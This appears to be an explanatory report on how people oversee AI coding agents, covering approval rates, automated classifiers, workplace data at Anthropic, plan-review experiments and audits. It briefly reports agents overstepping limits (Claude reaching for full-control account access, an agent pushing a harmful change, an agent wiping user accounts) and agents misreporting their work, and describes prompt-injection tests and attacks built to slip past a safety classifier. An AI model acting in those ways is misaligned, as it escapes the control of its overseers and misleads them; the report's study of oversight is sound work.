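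OpenAI has found similar habits among users of its agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users inside the company allowed every command beginning with "python". Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can act freely, and needs approval only for actions outside it. OpenAI now lets a second agent give that approval in place of the user.

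Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions, of which 720 went outside the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, so it stopped to ask the user only three times instead of 720. The 99% approval rate comes from an agent rather than a human, so it doesn't confirm Anthropic's 97%, but it does suggest that most such requests are harmless. If they are, a high human approval rate isn't proof of carelessness.

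On 14 August 2026, Anthropic likewise made an automated check the default for new sessions on several of its subscriptions. This will reduce the number of approvals even if users' attitudes stay the same. Requests, plans and corrections will then make up a larger share of human input, so anyone who compares sessions before and after the change could mistake the effect of the new default for a trend toward error patching.

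### How often the agent asks

An agent can give people more say over a goal by asking about it before doing the work. In the February study, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. When Claude stopped by itself, it did so 35% of the time to offer a choice between approaches and 13% of the time to ask about a vague or incomplete request.

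SWE-chat shows the opposite order, with questions from Claude Code in about 3% of turns and interruptions in about 4.5%. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. Baumann and colleagues counted uses of a tool that presents the user with a question and a set of options. Anthropic had a model read the turns and judge why Claude stopped, a method that could also count questions typed at the end of an ordinary reply. The reasons Anthropic lists for Claude stopping include gathering test results (21%) and requesting passwords or other access (12%), where Claude isn't asking the user to decide anything about the goal.

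The kind of work also matters. Apart from a broad "other" category, the most common request in SWE-chat was to explain existing code. Agents asked questions in 2.7% of turns when the task was to understand or test code, and in 6.8% when it was to write, restructure or connect it. The dates of the two studies are a less likely explanation, because the rate in SWE-chat stayed fairly steady. Applying Anthropic's method to SWE-chat, which is public, could settle much of this.

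### Capability or the passage of time

Models improved throughout these studies, but so much else changed that none of the trends can show the effect of capability alone.

| Trend | Who was compared | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| More auto-approval | New and experienced users | Heavy users may differ from the start, and approval was the default for beginners |
| More interruptions per turn | New and experienced users | Longer turns, harder tasks and fewer chances to refuse single actions |
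| Fewer interventions per session | Anthropic's staff in August and December 2025 | Staff gained practice, and the product improved |
| Fewer sessions for fixing code | All users from October 2025 to April 2026 | New users brought different kinds of work |

Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, according to Anthropic, so the number of sessions spent fixing code probably rose even though their share fell. Outside software, the fastest-growing groups of users were in management, sales and law, and these users may supervise an agent differently from programmers.

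The tasks changed too. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied Codex use, with a model estimating how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of sampled individual users who made at least one request estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. Harder tasks give an agent more opportunities to go wrong, so corrections per session could stay level even as the agent became much better.

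Users tended to make their largest requests first. The opening message of a Codex session was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for over an hour's work, which fits users setting a broad goal and then refining it. Users also moved some instructions out of the conversation and into "skills", reusable sets of instructions and tools. Between March and June 2026, the share of Codex users who used skills in a given week rose from 5.4% to 26.6%. Skills can hold a team's writing standards or a procedure for a recurring report, and a count of messages would miss these instructions.

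The longest Claude Code turns, those at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. There were no jumps when new models came out, though one might expect them if better models were driving the growth. Anthropic takes the lack of jumps as a sign that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and changes to the product also played a part.

That argument is weaker if people need time to discover what a new model can do. Melas-Kyriazi's *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* describes a study of 500 companies by Cursor and the economist Suproteem Sarkar. After better models arrived, developers first did more work of the same difficulty, and took on more complex work only four to six weeks later. A delay like this would make the effect of a release more gradual.

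The same study found that requests about architecture, the overall design of a program, rose 52% and requests for code review rose 51%. Weekly messages per user rose 44%, so if the figures are comparable, neither category gained much as a share of the total. The rise in architecture requests fits the theory that people move up to higher-level work, and the rise in review requests fits the theory that they are left checking the AI's work, although here they were asking the AI to help with the review. Another of Sarkar's studies found that more experienced programmers were more likely to ask an agent for a plan or an explanation, according to LeadDev.

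The design of a product can change how much people delegate even when the model stays the same. In its Economic Index, Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself, from 1 to 5. Among conversations that used its Sonnet models, those in Claude Code scored 0.26 points higher than those in its chat and office products. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in the chat and office products, but a single human prompt in Claude Code. Users' choice of product probably explains some of this difference, since a person who wants to hand over the whole article may pick Claude Code for that reason.

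*SWE-Together* (2026) comes closer to isolating capability by replaying the same work with different agents. It turns recorded coding sessions into repeatable tasks, with a simulated user making the requests and corrections. Better agent performance was strongly correlated with fewer corrections. The simulated user pursued broadly the same aims with every agent, so corrections should have made up a smaller share of its input with better agents. This counts against the composition claim, at least when a person's goals stay fixed.

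Unlike real people, the simulated user couldn't become more ambitious, lose interest or let the agent choose the next task. In SWE-chat, the share of agent-written code that survived into commits rose from 44% in the April release to 59% in September's, yet Baumann and colleagues found no clear fall in pushback over the year. The mix of developers and agents changed between the releases, but users may also have taken on harder work as the agents improved. A company could test this by randomly giving comparable users an older or a newer model, as Jahani and colleagues did with image generators, and then comparing how much they planned, corrected and missed.

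## Workplace studies: what the people who run agents now do

Session logs record what people type to an agent, but not what they do between messages or in the rest of the working day. A company can learn some of this about its own staff from their calendars and code histories, and by asking them about their work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) combines usage records with hiring data, meeting schedules and interviews with 17 employees.

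They suggest that Anthropic could be an early sign of how work will change elsewhere, because it has rebuilt so much of its work around agents. It is also an unusual place to work. In *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that one employee described an "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything.

### More output than people can read

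By August 2026, the agents that employees ran interactively worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. In the research departments the ratio was 19 to one. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (박정환, 2026), the researchers added up the time of every agent in a session, including helper agents that the main agent started, and left out waits of more than 30 minutes. They assumed that each employee worked 40 hours a week. If employees worked 50, the overall ratio would be 4.8 to one.

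The ratio measures how much agents do but doesn't show who decides what they do. A person could produce six agent hours with one broad request or with many small instructions.

Agents also spent about 80% of the elapsed time in interactive sessions waiting for a person. Someone with five such sessions open would have, on average, one agent working and four waiting. Much of the work still can't continue until a person responds, but the figure doesn't show what people do in the meantime. They might be reading the last result closely, answering another agent or taking a break. Hochstein notes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If people use some of the waiting time to think, shortening it could make oversight worse.

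The agents' requests also do little to show people what to look at first. One engineer compared the agents to children, one of whom announces "I need my juice box opened and it's an emergency" with as much concern as another who is bleeding. Hochstein attributes this to agents having a poor model of what the engineer is doing and which interruptions would be worthwhile. This is a problem for detection, because an overloaded reviewer has to concentrate on the riskiest items and can't do so if they all look equally urgent.

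Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long it would take each person to read everything their agents write in a week. Hochstein reports their figures for four groups of staff.

| Department | Hours of reading per week | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

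For non-technical employees overall, the reading would take about half the week. The estimate assumes they read 250 words a minute, which is reasonable for ordinary prose but fast for checking a contract. At a quarter of that speed, the legal staff would need 104 hours. But much of what an agent writes is probably code or intermediate notes that nobody needs to read in full.

An engineer who read for ten hours a week would get through about 2% of the total, so even conscientious engineers have to rely on samples, tests, summaries or other agents. How many errors they miss depends on how good those substitutes are, which the reading estimate doesn't measure.

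### Whether agent-written code lasts

If overloaded reviewers were letting through a lot of bad code, engineers should later have to remove more of it. Wilmers and colleagues tested this by comparing agent-written and hand-written code that the same person had committed in the same month and directory. They measured how much of each kind engineers deleted within 90 days, how much they deleted while fixing bugs, and how often they explicitly reverted a change. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that engineers removed or reverted the two kinds at the same rate.

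This comparison is fairly careful. It sets each engineer's agent-written code against their own hand-written code, so a difference in skill between heavy and light users of agents can't explain the result. Comparing code within the same directory also helps if people use agents mainly in the easier parts of a project. But people still choose which changes to hand over. If they keep the hard ones for themselves, agent-written code should last longer even if it's no better, so equal rates could hide a difference in quality.

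The comparison also starts only when someone commits the code. In SWE-chat, people deleted about 30% of agent-written lines before committing the rest. If Anthropic's engineers do the same, the equal rates describe agents' code after people have repaired it.

The detection claim has a more serious problem, because engineers usually revert a change only after noticing a fault. If they examine agent-written code less closely, they will take longer to find its faults, and some will remain undetected after 90 days. The study therefore gives some evidence that agent-written code isn't obviously worse, but it can't rule out a growing number of missed errors.

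The total number of errors can also grow while the error rate stays the same. Commits per engineer reached 5.1 times their December 2025 level. If an engineer used to make 100 commits a month and revert two, the same rate would now mean about ten reversions a month. Unnoticed faults could rise in the same proportion even if people were as good at catching them as before. The increase would be smaller if each commit now contains less code, which the commit count doesn't show.

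The researchers separately compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who did not, and found adopters produced more code afterwards. They acknowledge that engineers didn't adopt agents at random times. For example, an engineer might have started using an agent because a large coding project was about to begin, which would have raised their output anyway.

### What meta-work is

Employees have responded to the large volume of output partly by doing more work on managing agents, which Wilmers and colleagues call meta-work. Its share of interactive sessions rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. The infrastructure group had the highest share, at 29%. These figures are shares of sessions, not of people's time, although Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) describes the 22% as time.

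To get these figures, the researchers had an automatic classifier read 2,000 one-line summaries of sessions. As 박정환 describes it, a session counted as meta-work if the employee was doing one of these things instead of the underlying task:

- writing skills, the reusable instructions that agents consult
- planning or reviewing on behalf of other agents
- building dashboards and monitors for groups of agents
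- documenting how to work with them

Suppose an engineer finds that an agent has changed a database of user accounts. She tells it to undo the change, which is error patching, but the session still counts as ordinary work. She then writes a standing instruction that no agent may alter the accounts, which is goal setting because it sets a limit. She also builds a dashboard showing which agents have touched the database. This is neither error patching nor goal setting, because it only helps her monitor the agents. Finally, she sets up a second agent to check every proposed change, so that a machine does some of the error patching. The last three activities would count as meta-work.

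The rise from 10% to 22% is therefore not a rise in error patching, since an engineer could correct an agent repeatedly while building a feature without adding to the meta-work figure. Hochstein's examples of meta-work include writing specifications for runs with many agents, which does set goals, but most involve building and running systems to supervise agents, such as an agent that sorts other agents' requests, performance reviews for agents, and loops in which one agent reviews another's work. The classifier only decided whether a session was meta-work, so the 22% doesn't show how much of it was goal setting.

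There is separate evidence that the goal-setting part has grown. According to Dominguez, the company had 8,500 standing instructions for its agents, up from a few hundred a year earlier. The company tripled in size over that year, but the number of instructions per person still increased greatly. Some of the instructions may be trivial, and agents may have drafted many of them, but a single instruction can determine how agents handle thousands of actions.

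Some meta-work may also move people further from the agents' actions. An agent that sorts requests determines which ones a busy engineer sees first. If it ranks a dangerous request as routine, the engineer may never look at it. Catalini and colleagues raised the same risk about using one AI to check another, except that here the mistake happens before a person has seen anything.

People may also be setting goals outside their sessions with agents. The median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, and even technical staff who managed nobody spent 16% more. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that engineers are doing more strategic work, which takes more conversation. This would fit the theory that people move up to higher-level work, and session logs would not show it. But a company that triples in size usually needs more meetings whether or not it uses agents. Hochstein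 also quotes another explanation, that a break from managing agents "typically looks like jumping into a meeting."

The clearest example of people moving up comes from a product design team that used to write short text for Anthropic's website, including the greetings on Claude.ai. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the team began using AI to write this text in spring 2026, then moved on to writing evals (tests of how a model behaves) and prompts for Claude. Writing an eval means deciding what counts as a good answer, so it is fairly pure goal setting. However, an AI company has an unusual need for people who can do this, and a bank that automated its website text might have no such job to offer.

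Hiring managers now put more emphasis on autonomy and judgement and less on field-specific technical knowledge. The junior share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. That makes sense if agents do the well-defined tasks that juniors used to do, but Hochstein objects that companies need juniors who can become senior engineers. Catalini and colleagues described this problem as the "Missing Junior Loop", and it may extend beyond Anthropic. Dominguez cites research from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab in which employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% below that of their peers in less exposed jobs.

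Anthropic's interests affect how far to trust these results. Bot Mutiny relays a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the motives behind the study and its framing, shortly before an expected stock market listing. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits from impressive figures for agent hours and output, and it has not published the raw data others would need to check them. It gains less from disclosing that its staff can't read what the agents write, so that finding is somewhat easier to believe.

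### How much research Claude leads

Another way to measure people's role is by how much direction they give. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed an index of how much AI research is done by AI, and measures of how well people oversee agents and how the company allocates its computing power.

The index sorts work into levels by how much AI contributes and decides. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, places the important boundary between "AI collaborates" and "AI leads". At the "AI collaborates" level, AI works alongside people who still make the major decisions. At the "AI leads" level, people give only broad direction and AI makes more of the consequential choices, such as which line of research to pursue. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic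 says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at the "AI leads" level.

For example, a researcher might want to know why a model does badly on long documents. AI is collaborating if the researcher chooses an explanation to test, Claude runs the experiment, and the two discuss the result. AI is leading if the researcher asks Claude to find the cause and Claude decides what to test, which results to trust, and when to stop.

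Work at the "AI leads" level doesn't look much like error patching. The person still sets a goal, though a very general one, and may see too few intermediate results to have much to correct. They have given up most of Sheridan's planning function. Baum and colleagues would presumably ask whether that goal includes enough of the person's wider reasons to judge the result by.

The 26% was measured at one point in time, so it can't show that people are giving up more of the planning over time. Its meaning also depends on how research is counted. If every experiment counted equally, a hundred routine ones planned by Claude could outweigh ten important ones planned by people. Counting hours could skew the result further, because agents work many more hours than researchers.

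There is some outside evidence on how important the AI-led work is. METR, an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic from August to October 2026 using internal data and staff interviews. According to Globaia's summary, METR concluded that AI speeds up research mainly by helping researchers, and that it could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life". If both accounts are right, most of the work Claude leads is probably less central.

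METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup. A faster pace gives people less time to understand one model before they have to supervise the next.

Outsiders can't fully check that assessment either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster, and METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk. METR's independent opinion is worth more than the company's own, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

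The index's companion measure of oversight covers Anthropic's ability to oversee agents' actions on its systems and intervene in them. Wheatley explains that this matters because an agent may pass dozens of tasks to sub-agents, making the person who gave one instruction responsible for many chains of action. Oversight is meaningful only if somebody uses the ability to see and stop these actions. For example, a company could record every action and be able to stop any of them while its engineers read 2% of the output.

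Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company to verify these measures. Until they do, the measures warrant some caution, again because of Anthropic's interests. It published the index days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the leading developers to coordinate on slowing down. Anthropic has two motives to report a high figure for AI-led research, because it supports that call and advertises Claude.

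### What staff said in 2025

Anthropic (2025) studied its own staff a year earlier, when its models were much weaker. In August 2025 it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, then interviewed 53 of them. It also compared 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August of that year.

On average, employees used Claude in 59% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of it. They handed over tasks that were easy to verify, low-stakes or boring, and mostly kept strategy and the design decisions that depended on taste or knowledge of the organisation. One engineer gave a typical description: "I usually keep the high-level thinking and design." So at that stage people were still setting the goals and checking most of the work.

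Many expected this boundary to move, and judging by the transcripts, it was already moving. The share of transcripts devoted to designing or planning code rose from 1% to 9.9% in six months. People were increasingly involving Claude in planning, though not necessarily letting it make the decisions, since an engineer can use it to criticise a plan they have already made.

The average number of human turns per session also fell, from 6.2 to 4.1, while the longest run of actions Claude took without human input roughly doubled, from 9.8 to 21.2. Tasks became somewhat harder over the same period, so simpler work can't explain the fall. However, this count combines requests, corrections and approvals, and whether oversight has shifted toward error patching depends on which of these fell most.

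Some individual accounts come close to describing error patching. One person estimated that their job had become "70%+" reviewing and revising code instead of writing it. Others spent more time on certain tasks when they used Claude, because they had to debug and clean up its code or work hard to understand something they hadn't written. But in these accounts reviewing had replaced writing, and none of these people said they had stopped deciding what to build.

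In the interviews, engineers also raised what Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". Using Claude well requires supervising it, which takes coding skill that relying on Claude may erode. One engineer worried less about being unable to code alone than about being unable to use AI safely on important work. The engineers were experiencing the problem that Bainbridge described in plant operators.

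Engineers described how the skill might be lost. Someone who tracks down a difficult bug by hand reads a lot of code and documentation that has nothing to do with the bug, but learns how the whole system works along the way. Claude can take them straight to the bug, so they miss that learning. A security engineer gave an example of when such background knowledge mattered. Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", as a talented junior engineer might, and only someone with experience would have seen the danger.

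Not everyone was worried. Some thought they could recover their skills if they ever needed them, and some kept in practice by occasionally doing a task without Claude. Another argued that people who worry about getting rusty assume coding will one day go back to how it was. That is a good answer to someone who fears having to write code by hand again, but it does little to address the paradox of supervision, in which people need the skill to judge the machine's code. The interviews can't show whether anyone had lost that skill, and neither can the Trio experiment, which tested how people learn a new one.

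Anthropic openly describes the survey's weaknesses. Half the respondents answered a notice on the company's internal message channels. Of the people the researchers contacted directly, 31% replied. The researchers interviewed the first 53 people to respond. Nobody was anonymous, which probably encouraged praise for the company's product. Respondents voiced worries about supervision despite that pressure, so those worries are more believable than the reported gains in productivity. But people with strong opinions were more likely to volunteer, so the interviews can't show how common such worries were.

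### Other workplaces

Companies that don't build AI have also begun to reorganise around it. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring. They said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces instead of adding AI to existing ones.

A reorganised role could mainly involve deciding what agents should do or checking what they have done, so this finding alone doesn't favour either theory. The companies were all Anthropic's customers, and businesses that had tried Claude and given up would have described different experiences. If the reduction in hiring mostly affects beginners, as it did among Anthropic's own technical staff, the Missing Junior Loop could appear at these companies too.

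The best-known evidence for a wider range of jobs is a 2025 survey by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*. They collected 936 examples of generative AI use at work from 319 knowledge workers, people whose jobs mostly involve handling information. The respondents said their thinking had shifted from gathering information toward verifying what the AI gave them, from solving problems toward fitting the AI's answer into their own work, and from carrying out tasks toward what Lee and colleagues call task stewardship, which means guiding the AI and staying accountable for the result.

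Only verification is mainly a search for errors. Fitting an answer into a piece of work requires knowing what the work is for, because a correct answer can still be unsuitable. Stewardship includes telling the AI what to do, so it overlaps with goal setting. The survey therefore supports the idea that checking takes up more of people's effort, but not that checking is all they have left to do.

Lee and colleagues also found that people with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. This fits the idea that people check a system less as they come to trust it, which would support the detection claim. But the survey didn't test whether anyone's confidence was justified or whether they missed more errors. It may be sensible, for example, to trust an AI to fix commas without thinking much about it. The answers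 were also self-reported, and people may not notice when they fail to think critically. The respondents worked in many occupations, but most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which sells AI tools.

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, has a different interest because it competes with chatbots. About 49,000 people responded to its 2025 Developer Survey. The most common frustration with AI tools, reported by 66% of developers, was solutions that were almost right, and 45% complained that debugging AI-written code took more time. More developers distrusted the accuracy of AI output (46%) than trusted it (33%).

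These answers show that correction was a familiar part of working with AI in mid-2025. They don't show how much of developers' work it made up, because developers who are asked about frustrations naturally mention repairs rather than planning. The tools have improved a great deal since then. They probably produce fewer almost-right solutions now, but the ones that remain may be harder to spot.

Surveys like these also can't show whether a reviewer stops the errors that matter most, but individual incidents sometimes can. In one case from the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 incident report, an agent tried to get a harmful change into a software project, and the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, refused it. The maintainer understood enough to see that the change was harmful and had the power to keep it out, so this was meaningful oversight, even though the maintainer was reacting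 to an agent's work. However, a single refusal doesn't show how many harmful changes other maintainers have accepted without noticing.

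## Ways to keep human judgement on goals, and how they have fared

The maintainer who refused the harmful change was judging finished work. Permission prompts require much more frequent decisions, often one per command. People who want to improve oversight disagree about what should replace these prompts.

### The dispute over approving each action

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because agents ask people to approve step after step, produce more text than anyone can follow, and take over the work that kept people's skills fresh. They want developers and employers to ensure that the system supports an overseer's attention and skill, and they group their proposals into six kinds.

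| Kind of remedy | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Recording your own view before seeing the agent's; answering a question such as what assumption an approval rests on |
| Decision design | Limits on what an agent may do without approval; reviewing related changes as one batch; automated checks |
| Behavioural monitoring | Planted errors; audits; a warning when review time falls but the approval rate doesn't |
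| Training and exercises | Regular work without AI; lessons in what kinds of error to expect |
| Workload and scheduling | Enforced breaks; rotation between tasks; shared shifts for long or risky jobs |
| Role design | Reviewers who know the subject, gain nothing from approving, and earn rewards for careful review |

They admit that some of these methods have drawbacks. Tracking how people review is a form of workplace surveillance, and reviewers may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the job. Early evidence also suggests that users dislike systems that make them rely less on AI.

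Anthropic argued in its February study that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters" and doesn't require approving every action. It advised governments not to mandate such approvals, which it thinks would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. Its evidence included the habits of experienced Claude Code users and a sample of nearly a million tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) by agents that other companies had built on its models. In that sample, people appeared to be involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex, partly because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

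Mitchell and colleagues ran no experiment of their own. They rely on older automation research, developers' accounts of losing focus, and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This evidence makes a decline in supervisors' ability plausible, but brain activity in essay writers is only indirect evidence that reviewers will miss faults. None of the sources measures how much ability someone loses in a year of supervising agents.

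Anthropic's evidence has a different gap: it measures how often people interrupt, but not whether they did so in time or stopped the actions that mattered. If a user overlooks a dangerous command, they don't interrupt, so the measure misses the error. Anthropic also concedes that its figures for human involvement are probably too high, and that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release.

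Neither side defends approving every action. Several of Mitchell and colleagues' proposals, including batch review and automated checks, would reduce approvals. The two sides disagree about whether a person who no longer approves each step will stay alert and skilled enough to notice when to step in. Anthropic's data can't settle that, and the answer depends largely on whether the remedies work.

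*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) divides oversight into steering an agent, monitoring it in real time and auditing it afterwards. A remedy that helps with one may not help with the others.

### Reviewing the plan before work starts

A plan is much shorter than the work it leads to, and it is easy to change. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, but this rate does not measure whether people's changes improve a plan.

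*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent built on GPT-3.5, which handled six everyday tasks such as making payments and booking trips. Half the participants could edit the agent's plan, and half had to accept it. Within each half, some could also correct the agent while it carried out the plan. The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5. The ranges below cover both the groups that could correct the agent during execution and those that could not.

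| Task | Plan rating, unedited | Plan rating, after editing | Correct results, unedited plan | Correct results, edited plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1, with a flawed plan | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10–13% |
| Task 4, with a perfect plan | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 89–95% | 75–82% |
| Task 6, with a perfect plan that the agent often failed to follow | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6–23% | 3–22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 53–54% | 47–56% |

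People's edits made the plans slightly worse on average and had no reliable effect on the results. Editing rescued a few runs of the task with the worst plan, but it spoiled some runs that would have gone well. People deleted steps more than twice as often as they added them, which can easily damage a complete plan. They were also poor at spotting the three flawed plans among the six. Between 79% and 97% of the people who couldn't edit those three plans trusted them.

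This is discouraging for plan review as a way to catch errors. As agents improve, more of their plans will be sound, so users will have fewer bad plans to fix but just as many chances to make a good one worse. But the participants worked from the same instructions as the agent, so they had no information that it lacked. Real users, like the developer with the delete feature, often do have such information and can supply it when they review the plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* didn't test plan review under those conditions.

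The last of the three tasks shows another limit. The plan was perfect, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the instructions, so a person who approved the plan and walked away would usually have got the wrong trip. Letting people correct the agent during the run raised the success rate from about 5% to about 22%.

People may review plans better if they first answer questions that make them think harder. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft from GPT-4o. Three of the tasks each contained one planted, plausible error. Before the final judgement, one group answered questions about the assumptions behind each step, another considered what would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a control group did neither.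 The assumptions group accepted faulty work least often, significantly less than the what-if group but not significantly less than the control group. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful.

In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group had less than half the control group's odds of judging correctly. This analysis ranked the four groups in exactly the reverse order of the raw rates, yet Ghosh and colleagues describe the two rankings as consistent. One possible explanation is that the second analysis swapped right and wrong answers. The raw rates are simpler and so probably safer, but they are not firm evidence that asking these questions is better than asking none.

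People could instead write the specification themselves before the agent proposes anything. This avoids the problem the poetry editors had, and it worked reasonably well for the students who outlined their own stories. Writing a specification is goal setting, so it bears directly on the composition claim. The specification also gives later reviewers something to check the work against, though it won't help them find the step where the agent departed from it.

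### Agents that ask

An agent that asks about an unclear request can draw out a goal the person never thought to state. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) sets out a procedure in which an agent checks a plan for ambiguities before carrying it out. If it finds an important choice that nobody has settled, it must ask before doing any work that depends on the answer.

The procedure also covers choices that come up later. Once the agent has made ten tool calls or worked for five minutes, it has to review its results before reporting them. It also has to review any tool failure or important change in its approach. It can then continue, correct its work, ask the person, or report a conclusion with its limits stated. This is useful because some requests arise only from something that happens partway through a session, as the replayed sessions in *SWE-WhatIf* showed.

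Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions and recommends that other developers do the same with their models. Claude Code asks more often on harder tasks, but Anthropic acknowledges that it may still stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. How often it asks doesn't show whether the answers improved the work.

Tang and colleagues traced only about 15% of breakdowns in the published coding sessions to an unclear instruction, so most of the others would presumably have happened even if agents had asked the right question every time. Such questions could help much more with misread intentions, 44% of which were traced to an unclear instruction.

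An agent also has to notice that there is something to ask, and it won't if it assumes that "delete" means permanent deletion. And people can click through questions as they click through permission prompts, especially if one answer is marked as recommended. Mitchell and colleagues suggest offering real alternatives at important steps instead of a single proposal to accept or reject. A fair experiment would record what each person wants before the agent starts, randomly assign whether the agent asks questions, and compare how closely the results match what people wanted.

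### Automated checks, with people kept for what can't be undone

Anthropic's classifier, which stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers, has had harder tests since. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the successful attacks to strengthen the classifier, and Apollo then tried a set that Anthropic had never seen. According to Anthropic, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Over both sets, the share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed these attacks to get through, so the miss rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

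Another test, by the company Trajectory Labs, shows very little about what the classifier adds, because the models already resisted nearly all of the attacks without it. The company ran 72 scenarios, ten times each, in which a web page or file contained hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent. No attack succeeded against the Claude models it tested with the classifier on, and only 0.09% succeeded with no classifier and no prompts.

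An automated check can protect a limit that someone has set, as an incident at Anthropic shows. An employee asked for read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the account. A classifier caught the mismatch. If the employee had asked for full control by mistake, there would have been no mismatch. Automated checks can therefore reduce missed errors without changing how much control people have over goals.

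They could also leave people time to look properly at the few actions that can't be undone, which is the strongest practical argument against requiring approval for every action. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the reviewer facing 10,000 actions a day in the earlier example would have 80 to check, which would take 40 minutes instead of 83 hours.

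When the classifier in Claude Code's automatic mode blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. It goes back to asking for approval each time only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Deciding which actions are irreversible also takes judgement, and software can get it wrong. The agent that wiped a developer's user accounts was changing how people logged in at the time. Harm can also build up from actions that are each easy to reverse, like the declined meetings in Baum and colleagues' thought experiment.

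Somebody then has to oversee the classifier. Anthropic writes the default rules, and administrators can add actions that the classifier must never allow, even when a user asks. Writing such a rule is goal setting, though a few people do it on behalf of many. Checking the classifier involves attacks like Apollo's, which an ordinary customer can't easily repeat, so most users will have to rely on the developer and the testers it hires.

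### Audits and planted errors

Audits and planted errors measure how well people review, while the other remedies mostly depend on good reviewing without measuring it. In a random audit, someone slowly examines a sample of past decisions. In the earlier example, where 0.5% of actions were faulty, a sample of 200 would contain one fault on average, and about 37% of such samples would contain none. Random audits are therefore a poor way to find individual faults, but they are better at estimating how many get through and at revealing patterns that no single action shows.

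Auditors also need more than the agent's own summary. Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing summaries with the raw record of what the agent did, which is sensible because agents in published sessions often misreported their work. An error in *From Review to Reuse* (2026), where people judged finished agent runs, shows the need for a careful comparison. An agent was supposed to add new customer reviews to a spreadsheet. It read the reviews already there but didn't use them to filter out the old ones. An auditor who checked only whether the agent had read the sheet would have missed the error.

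When reviewers miss planted errors, Mitchell and colleagues would give them a break, a different task or more training. They would test agents similarly, for example by asking for a summary of a deliberately deleted file to see whether the agent reports that it can't do the task.

*EduPanel* and Anthropic's experiment with paid testers showed that planted errors work as a measure of how well people review. It is less certain that they improve reviewing. There is some hope from visual search research, where bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced misses but also increased false alarms.

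Measuring one reviewer's catch rate takes many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 14 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. A manager who sent someone for retraining after two misses would often be reacting to chance. Pooling results across a team gives a usable figure much sooner and is less like surveillance.

Planting errors is the most useful of these remedies for testing the detection claim, but it is less useful for goals. An employer can plant a command that breaks a written rule, but not one that violates a wish the user has never expressed.

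### AI critics that point to likely faults

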